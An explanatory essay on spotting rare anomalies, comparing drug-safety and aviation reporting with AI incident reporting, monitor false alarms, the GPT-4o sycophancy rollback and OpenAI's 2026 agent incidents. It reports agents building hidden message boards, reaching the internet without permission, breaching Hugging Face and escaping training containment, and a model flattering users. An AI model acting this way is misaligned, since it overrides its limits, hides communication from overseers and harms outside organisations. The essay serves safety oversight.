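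The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the same ratio and calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting." The table counts reports, not patients, so the invented drug would have a PRR of 3 whether ten thousand or ten million people had taken it. The ratio therefore cannot give a patient's risk. To find out whether the drug damages the liver, someone has to read the case reports, look for other causes and, if necessary, compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

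Publicity can change the ratio without any change in the drug. Suppose a newspaper links the new drug to liver injury, and doctors then send in six cases they would not otherwise have reported. The drug now has 12 liver reports out of 206, and its PRR rises from 3 to 5.8.

Under-reporting has the opposite effect, even when it doesn't change the ratio. If doctors reported only half as many reactions of every kind, the PRR would still be 3. But there would be just three liver cases and a chi-squared of about 4.0, so losing one more of these cases would eliminate the signal. Uneven under-reporting also distorts the ratio. Doctors are unlikely to report a reaction they don't suspect the drug of causing, and regulators most need to hear about those reactions.

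Publicity can also stop reports. Haverkos (2016) recalls in *A recruit enters the Epidemic Intelligence Service* that physicians stopped reporting toxic shock syndrome to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, after the press linked it to Rely tampons. The disease seemed to have disappeared. But epidemiologists in Minnesota and Wisconsin regularly phoned senior doctors at large hospitals and kept hearing of new cases, even after Rely had left the market. A bacterial toxin caused the disease, and the tampon's design had only increased the risk.

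Like Hodoscope, the PRR compares one group of records with the others, but it can only count reactions that already have a name. It may reveal an unexpected link between a drug and a known illness. If the illness is new, doctors will record its symptoms under several existing names, and no row of the table will stand out.

### Five cases of pneumonia

AIDS was a new illness of this kind. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), published on June 5, described five young gay men treated at three Los Angeles hospitals, two of whom had died. Five cases of pneumonia in a large city would normally be unremarkable, but Pneumocystis pneumonia almost never occurs in adults with healthy immune systems. Haverkos reports that a CDC officer had reviewed 194 American cases from 1967 to 1970 and linked 191 to weakened immunity. The other three patients were infants. Four of the Los Angeles men had previously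 been healthy, and none of the five knew each other.

Sandy Ford, who handled drug requests at the CDC in Atlanta, noticed the same thing from the orders she received. Pentamidine, a treatment for this pneumonia, was not yet licensed in the US, and doctors could get it only from the CDC. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016) describes how requests for it increased in early 1981. Most earlier patients had been children, but these were adult men. One doctor asked for a second course because the first had failed, which had never happened before. Another told Ford about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. She alerted her supervisor.

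Ford had no formal medical training, and nobody had asked her to look for epidemics. But she kept careful records and handled requests from all over the country, so she knew what a normal month looked like. A doctor in New York with one or two such patients did not have that baseline.

The comparison also matters when investigators look for a cause. All five Los Angeles men had signs of infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and all five had used inhalant drugs. The CDC's report cited a study that had found antibodies to the virus in 94% of gay men, and a CDC survey at venereal disease clinics found that 85% of gay men had used nitrite inhalants in the previous five years. Five such men would quite often share both traits by chance. Cytomegalovirus nevertheless remained everyone's leading suspect, according to Haverkos, and James Curran, who led the investigation, hoped the inhalants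 were to blame because the solution would then be simple.

### Counting cases before the cause is known

Curran assigned Haverkos, a new recruit, to write a case definition, the criteria investigators use to decide which patients to count. His draft required a confirmed diagnosis of Kaposi's sarcoma or of a life-threatening infection typical of weakened immunity. The patient had to be between 15 and 60 and have no known reason for a weak immune system, such as cancer treatment. Haverkos included an infection if at least half of its published cases had occurred in people with weakened immunity. Cryptococcal meningitis barely qualified, and tuberculosis did not. The definition excluded one of the original five men because he had previously had a lymphoma.

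Because the definition did not mention a virus, a drug or the patient's sexuality, doctors in different cities could count the same condition while disagreeing about its cause. After what had happened with toxic shock, Haverkos did not want to depend on doctors to call in, so CDC officers also contacted hospitals regularly, including hospitals in cities with small gay populations, such as Tallahassee and Oklahoma City. By the end of 1981 the CDC had 159 cases, according to Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS*. By mid-September 1982 it had 593, and CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* estimated that the number of new cases was doubling about every six months.

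The CDC asked doctors to report AIDS patients who had none of the known risk factors, "to avoid a reporting bias." A definition restricted to gay men would have confirmed the first impression that the disease affected only them. Cases among people with hemophilia, recipients of blood transfusions, infants and female partners of male patients made it increasingly clear that an infection was spreading through blood and sex.

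The strict criteria missed milder forms of the illness, such as persistently swollen lymph nodes, which were much more common. One of the first hemophilia patients with the pneumonia was over 60, so he did not count as a case, though the CDC mentioned him in a footnote. The agency revised the definition in 1985, 1987 and 1993 as knowledge of the disease improved.

In March 1983, two months before French scientists described the virus, federal health agencies advised people at high risk not to donate blood and warned against sexual contact with people known or suspected to have AIDS. Curran and Jaffe, who both worked on the investigation, consider the advice "essentially correct" in retrospect, and later knowledge of the virus supports them. But even this alert system was late. Stored blood samples from a group of 7,000 gay men in San Francisco showed that about 30% already had the virus when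 the first cases came to light in 1981. People also remember Ford's hunch because it was right, and no comparable record exists of the odd clusters that turned out to be nothing, so AIDS is an unusually favorable example.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after an identical misunderstanding. The United pilots told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it had not known what to do with the information.

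The FAA began a reporting program in 1975. NASA has run it since April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think might compromise safety, including a confusing procedure that has not yet hurt anyone. NASA does not discipline pilots, so they can admit a mistake to it without telling the regulator.

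FAA regulations forbid the agency to use ASRS reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The reporter also gets limited immunity, which gives pilots an incentive to report their own errors. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years and must have sent the report within ten days.

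NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 per working day. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and decide which ones need full analysis. The reports are confidential but not anonymous, so an analyst can phone the reporter with questions. Afterwards NASA removes the identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroys the original. The rest of the record goes into a public database.

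When a report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert to whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 they had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Between 2014 and 2023, "Other" was the third most common subject of an alert, after airport facilities and aircraft systems, with about 14% of the total. These hazards would not have fit properly on a form that offered only the named subjects.

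The benefits are harder to measure. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. AOPA traces the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, to ASRS reports. But NASA's figures cover reports, alerts and studies, not accidents prevented, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

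### How AI reporting compares

Much of what these systems can do depends on five features: a low threshold for reporting, room for events that fit no category, a denominator for calculating rates, protection for reporters, and someone whose job is to read the reports. AI developers and public incident databases have some of these features.

The threshold for reporting is low for ordinary ChatGPT users, who can send OpenAI feedback with a conversation ID that lets staff find the logs. Formal reporting channels are narrower. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 and found that Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's accepted only security vulnerabilities or safety incidents. The public AI Incident Database also accepts hazards, but its definition of an incident requires an alleged harm or near harm. It is unclear whether the goblin metaphors would have qualified for any of these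 formal channels.

Often nobody collects reports of near misses either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Longpre and colleagues have built a broader form, also called FLARE-AI, which accepts reports of any flaw and has only six required questions.

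Many AI incident forms have room for free text, but experts disagree about how much to rely on it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative reports. They add that a list of AI technologies drawn up before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other." *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative text, which can expose private information, and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That would protect users, but a report of new behavior might lose the only part that described it. NASA keeps the narrative in its aviation reports and removes the names, but this is harder with a chatbot conversation, where the private details may be needed to understand what happened.

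Developers have a denominator for calculating how often a problem occurs, because they can count their own conversations and know which model produced each one, but public databases lack one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, find incidents in news articles. These databases also lack the activity logs that would help identify causes.

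Drug regulators devised the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for cases where they have reports but no count of users. An AI database could try the same comparison, with models in place of drugs and kinds of behavior in place of reactions. But it would need consistent labels, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's several classification schemes to all its entries. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect the model's name but not its version or whether the user reached it through a website or another product. Even with better labels, publicity would distort the ratio, because many reports come from news coverage. The AI Incident Database also ranks its contributors on a leaderboard, which brings in more reports but makes the totals depend partly on a few enthusiasts.

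Protection for people who report problems is uneven. Only three of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports: those of Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and CERT, a center that coordinates responses to software flaws. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that four explicitly gave employees a way to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Anthropic and xAI let employees anonymously report breaches of the company's safety commitments, but this does not cover a model that merely seems strange.

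Anonymity also gives reporters less protection than the FAA's waiver, which covers people who report their own mistakes even if the regulator identifies them. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal that AI should follow aviation in separating incident reports from legal liability. It adds that operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicize them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to a European aviation regulation that makes some reports compulsory but still protects reporters, by requiring authorities to remove identifying details and not to punish them.

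About half the developers' policies describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents, including teams that review alerts. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational failures, so the share may differ for strange model behavior, but developers would still miss a lot if they read only what their monitors flagged.

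Hardly anyone reads reports from several developers together with the logs needed to understand them. Eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinate with other organizations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both companies' models. Airlines were in a similar position in 1974, when United's report did not reach other airlines. FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers and databases, but it does not store the reports, so each recipient would still have to notice the pattern on its own.

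## What AI laboratories do with early reports

A report can fail to lead to action even inside one company, because the person who notices something odd often has no power to stop a training run or a release. Other people first have to decide how serious it is and weigh it against their other priorities. OpenAI has published accounts of two occasions when staff noticed a problem early and the company went ahead anyway.

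### Who receives a report and who can stop a release

At OpenAI, any employee may flag suspected misbehavior by a model, and the safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the teams then sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it needs no investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases, which generally involve other organizations, take longer. An employee who is overruled about publication can appeal to senior leadership. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), such disagreements now go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments.

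Those deadlines are for publication. Some problems need a response within minutes, and the first report of these is likely to come from a monitor. For example, if a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system alerts security staff and is supposed to pause the work automatically.

The most obvious reason to act quickly on a report is its severity. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rates loss of control over AI on a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the controls). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts several incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2, partly because the models had moved from test environments into real systems. But a severity scale is of limited use for an anomaly, such as a vague change in a model's tone, because nobody yet knows what harm it could do and a complaint about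 it would score close to zero.

A new kind of behavior can deserve attention even when it is not severe. In September 2026 OpenAI published a report on self-replicating prompt injections, malicious instructions that make one AI agent pass them on to others. The company had seen them only in simulations. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, explains that OpenAI published the finding because the pattern was new.

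Engineers also try to reproduce the behavior so that they can test explanations of it. But if a behavior is rare, failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. If something happens once in 100,000 conversations, an engineer who tries 100 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

A rise in anomalous behavior may matter more than any single case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a search of old training records with improved monitors. Over one training run, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information with other agents without permission. OpenAI found this trend only afterwards, when it knew what to look for. One such act could be an oddity, but a rising rate suggests that training is reinforcing the behavior.

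Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds two mandatory safety reviews. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

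### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms if the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose a chat product handles 10 million conversations a day, and a strange behavior occurs in one in 100,000. The monitor catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of normal conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
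| Behavior absent | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| All conversations | 100,094 | 9,899,906 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about one in 1,050. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each alarm, a single day's alarms would occupy more than 400 people for eight hours. In general, if the behavior occurs with frequency p, the monitor catches a share s of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of normal ones, then

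share of alarms that are real = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to be about equal to p·s. In this example, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 normal conversations, instead of one in 100.

Real frequencies can be almost as low. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and, as IST reports, found six in which Claude had reached outside systems without permission, or one run in 23,501. The monitor in the example would probably have caught all six or missed one, and it would have raised about 1,410 false alarms. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Zhong and colleagues used to compare their AI judges, it would have raised about 7,050.

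Developers can reduce the number of flagged conversations by checking them again. If a second monitor with the same accuracy examines all 100,094, about 90 real cases and 1,000 false alarms remain. After a third check, about 86 real cases and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the monitors make different mistakes. If all three flag a scene from a crime novel as a real confession, the extra checks don't remove that false alarm. Grouping similar alarms also helps, because a reviewer who recognizes one as Dungeons & Dragons statistics can dismiss the whole group.

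The arithmetic applies to searches through enormous numbers of records, not to an expert tester's remark. A tester who spends an afternoon with a new model is very unlikely to encounter a one-in-100,000 fault. If the model seems strange to that tester, either the strange behavior is fairly common or the tester is mistaken, and a second tester can help determine which.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

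Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the results of its planned tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of these testers explicitly reported it and no launch test measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

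OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and a large number of favorable scores. It launched the update because the test users had liked it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) he argues that trusting measurements over gut feeling is central to how AI researchers work.

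The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. ChatGPT was flattering its users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

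OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

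If that account is correct, the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for doing well on such ratings. A model that won approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. Only the testers judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI then changed its rules for launching models. It had previously blocked launches mostly because a model might help malicious users, and had used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Now problems with behavior and personality could block a launch too, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results were good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even small updates, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It did not specify how much unease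 among testers would stop a launch.

### Messages between agents, May to July 2026

The early signs in 2026 were more than hunches, but different people saw them. On May 12, during a training run in which agents were supposed to work separately, one of OpenAI's agents left a note asking others about a missing file. More notes followed and grew into a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

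On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared software service that held the messages, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Their team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which accidentally erased the messages. The evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

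Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had found an AI agent inside its systems. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it linked their activity to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, about eight weeks after the internal team's first observation.

The June alert was real, and the responders found its source but misjudged how much it mattered, so the false-alarm arithmetic does not explain this failure. In July the outage looked like a familiar problem, a broken service with a security hole, and the team could repair it without asking why the agents had been so active. If the team had copied the service's contents before rebuilding it, someone might have read the messages.

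OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were, so judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed that month. The handling of the late-May observation is harder to excuse, because a team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access, yet the people in charge in July did not know what that team had found. A United Airlines warning in 1974 also failed to reach the people who needed it, though they worked for a different company.

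### What a company can do once it takes a report seriously

The available responses differ a great deal in speed, and the fast ones seldom reach the cause.

| Response | How quickly it takes effect | Whether it reaches the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model | Hours | No |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Removes it, without identifying it |
| Retrain | Days to months | Possibly, if engineers know the cause |
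| Pause training or testing | Seconds to hours | No, but allows time to look for it |
| Withhold a release | Immediately | No, but keeps the model from the public |
| Disclose | Days to months | No, but others can check for the same problem |

An instruction is fast to add because it does not change the model's weights, but this also means that telling a model not to mention goblins would not remove whatever had produced the habit. Rolling back to an earlier version is more thorough and does not require a diagnosis. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o before it knew which change had caused the flattery, though the rollback also discarded the update's improvements. A rollback is possible only if an earlier version without the fault exists.

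Retraining can address the cause if someone has identified it. After the July attack, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods, so a new run could stop rewarding them. But on September 20, 2026, a research model gained limited internet access during training even though, as 北京商报 notes, its training already penalized such behavior. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with additional alignment measures. Repeating the existing penalty alone would probably not have been enough.

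The September case also shows how long a pause can take to begin after a problem is detected. A monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system doesn't depend on a researcher remembering to include a stop function in a particular program, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

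Besides stopping that run, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It found the gap in its barriers and added blocks in two independent layers. ChatGPT remained available to the public throughout. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

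OpenAI had already announced a narrower pause on August 18, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links the pause to the July attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's highest category of ability in cyberattacks. The technology site TechSpot reported that the largest planned training run remained on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test its safeguards. Such a pause is useful mainly because it gives a laboratory time for this kind of research.

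Both pauses addressed two possible causes at once, weak barriers and a model that tries to get past them. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have cautioned that basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient security and unexpectedly fast progress in the models' abilities. Closing a security gap takes days and removes one route, but it does not change what the model will try next. The blogger thezvi makes a similar criticism of another OpenAI response in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He praises the company for pausing internal use and publishing the details, but thinks that better safeguards do not fix the basic problem if a model will still ignore its restrictions to finish a task.

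Withholding a model protects the public while a concern about its behavior is unresolved. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the tests were favorable and only the testers objected. The Astra decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release date over a model's behavior, but not that it would do so when testers have only a hunch that something is wrong.

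A model withheld from release can still do damage inside the company. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Isolation then offers less protection, so the company relies more on the model's own behavior and on monitoring. Before a public release, staff review the alarms from this period to see whether the model's behavior has changed, which lets them reconsider any weak signals that were recorded.

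Disclosing an incident can alert people who do not know they are affected, although it does not change the model. When Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems during tests, two of the companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Disclosure has often been slow. The six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026 dated back as far as October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that agents had used a public wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. If outsiders had known about the wiki, they could have looked for similar messages elsewhere. OpenAI now says it will investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, so it should learn of more near misses.

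### The cost of acting on hunches

If any tester's unease could block a release, a company might never release anything. Lambert points out that many models seem odd and that working out what is wrong with one can be very hard. Testers start to doubt themselves, and relying on their judgment "feels risky."

A company that stopped an update whenever a tester complained could block most of its good updates. Suppose, for example, that 20 people test each update, and each has an independent 5% chance of complaining about a good one. The chance that at least one of them complains about a good update is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

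The company could instead wait until at least three of its 20 testers complain. If they form their opinions independently, only about 8% of good updates would be delayed. If each tester has a 30% chance of feeling uneasy about a bad update, about 96% of bad updates would draw at least three complaints. The calculation fails if the testers discuss the model first, because one person's doubt may spread, or a confident colleague may talk everyone out of it. The company would have to collect their impressions separately before showing anyone the scores.

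A complaint also doesn't have to lead to an indefinite halt. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Holding each for a week would have added five weeks of delay in total over that year. The burden is greater for the most capable models, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI believes stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

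The objection is weaker for the signals missed in 2026. In May, the internal team had seen agents do specific things that the rules forbade, and telling the security staff would not have delayed any release. Delaying GPT-4o would have helped only if someone had used the time to investigate the complaint, for instance by asking the uneasy testers which conversations had bothered them and building a test from those conversations.

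## Tracing strange outputs to a cause

OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. Staff started checking the model's conversations for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words in the check.

### From a hunch to a count

The count supported the researcher. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate, so these percentages don't show how common the words were. If "goblin" had appeared in one response in 100,000 before the launch, it would have risen to about one in 36,000, and most users would never have seen it. At the time, OpenAI thought the numbers did not look "especially alarming."

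This was a reasonable judgment about harm, since goblin metaphors are harmless, but it led to a delay of several months. Staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI began a second analysis. By the time it found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5. The company could have checked in November which conversations the goblins came from, although the pattern may have been too faint then to give a clear answer.

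### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The "Nerdy" instructions described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language." When OpenAI sorted the goblin mentions by personality, most came from Nerdy.

| | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, relative to the average |
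|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342 |

A mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other (26.7 divided by 0.342). Unlike a proportional reporting ratio, this figure is based on a count of all responses.

A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the prompt alone could have caused it. A model told to be playful may mention goblins even if nothing went wrong in its training. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one release to the next.

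Engineers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not, so a difference in subject could not explain a difference in score. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

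A signal with no bias for or against the words would favor them in roughly half the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing the effect. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and the result would be even less likely with more datasets. OpenAI also did not publish the size of the difference in scores, so it is hard to judge how strongly the signal pushed the model toward goblins.

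The comparison does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin" either. Responses that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Engineers could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the otherwise unchanged response again. OpenAI did not report such a test.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A habit can spread this way to responses without the prompt and still be far more common with it. For example, if mentions per 100,000 responses rose from 780 to 2,340 with the prompt and from 10 to 30 without it, both rates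 would triple, but the rate with the prompt would still be 78 times the rate without it.

OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. The two rates rose together, which fits that explanation, but another change in training that affected both conditions could have had the same effect.

Training a model on its own responses can strengthen such a habit. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Engineers then reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples learns to mention goblins too. From then on, the habit can continue without the original reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin." It also identified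 "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users began getting the same kind of responses as everyone else, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about 66%. The other third of mentions didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words, but too late for GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI had identified the signal. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The increase fits the feedback loop, but the reward signal may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly.

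### What the instruction fixed

OpenAI employees noticed that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added a one-sentence instruction that banned goblins, pigeons and all other creatures from the model's answers unless the user's question clearly called for them. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that the sentence appeared twice in the prompt OpenAI had posted online. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), users discovered the instruction, and OpenAI published its explanation after enough people were talking about it.

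The instruction covered only Codex. Arena, a website that evaluates models, used no such instruction and found that creature words increased with GPT-5.5. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) collects examples from users, including a recommendation of camera equipment for "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode." When one user posted a GPT-5.5 remark about a "perf gremlin," an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry." OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the creature words.

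A ban on words may also miss other forms of the same habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked much more like a goblin.

The Codex prompt may have had side effects. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI explained the habit, describes asking GPT-5.5 ten times whether goblins were good or bad. The model answered "bad" every time without the Codex prompt and "good" every time with it. The prompt contains many other instructions, so the ban on goblins may not have caused the difference.

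### Glitch tokens

Strange words can also come from a model's vocabulary. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Developers choose the vocabulary by running a program over a large collection of text, and the model then learns to use each token during training. If the two steps use different text, the vocabulary can include a token that almost never appears in the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo) identifies this mismatch as the cause of "glitch tokens."

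*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) first documented the problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3. *All the demons hiding in your AIs… ranked!* (Pollak, 2026) recounts that Rumbelow was clustering tokens by their embeddings and kept finding the same odd strings near the center of every cluster. When the researchers asked a model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp," it answered "distribute." It responded to a string of question marks and hyphens with an insult.

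The tokens had mundane origins, even though the insult might suggest a hostile persona. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces SolidGoldMagikarp to a Reddit user and several other tokens to the code of shopping websites. GPT-4 had a similar problem with "davidjl," which it repeated as "jndl" or "JDL." Willison (2023) suggests that this token came from a user who had posted 163,477 times in a Reddit forum for counting. A username appears often enough in a forum like that to become a token, but the posts teach a model little about what the name means.

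ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by February 14, 2023, though Rumbelow and Watkins could still get very strange behavior from other OpenAI models. Land and Bartolo have since developed ways to detect under-trained tokens using the vocabulary and the model's weights, so developers can look for them before a user enters one.

### Faults in the machinery

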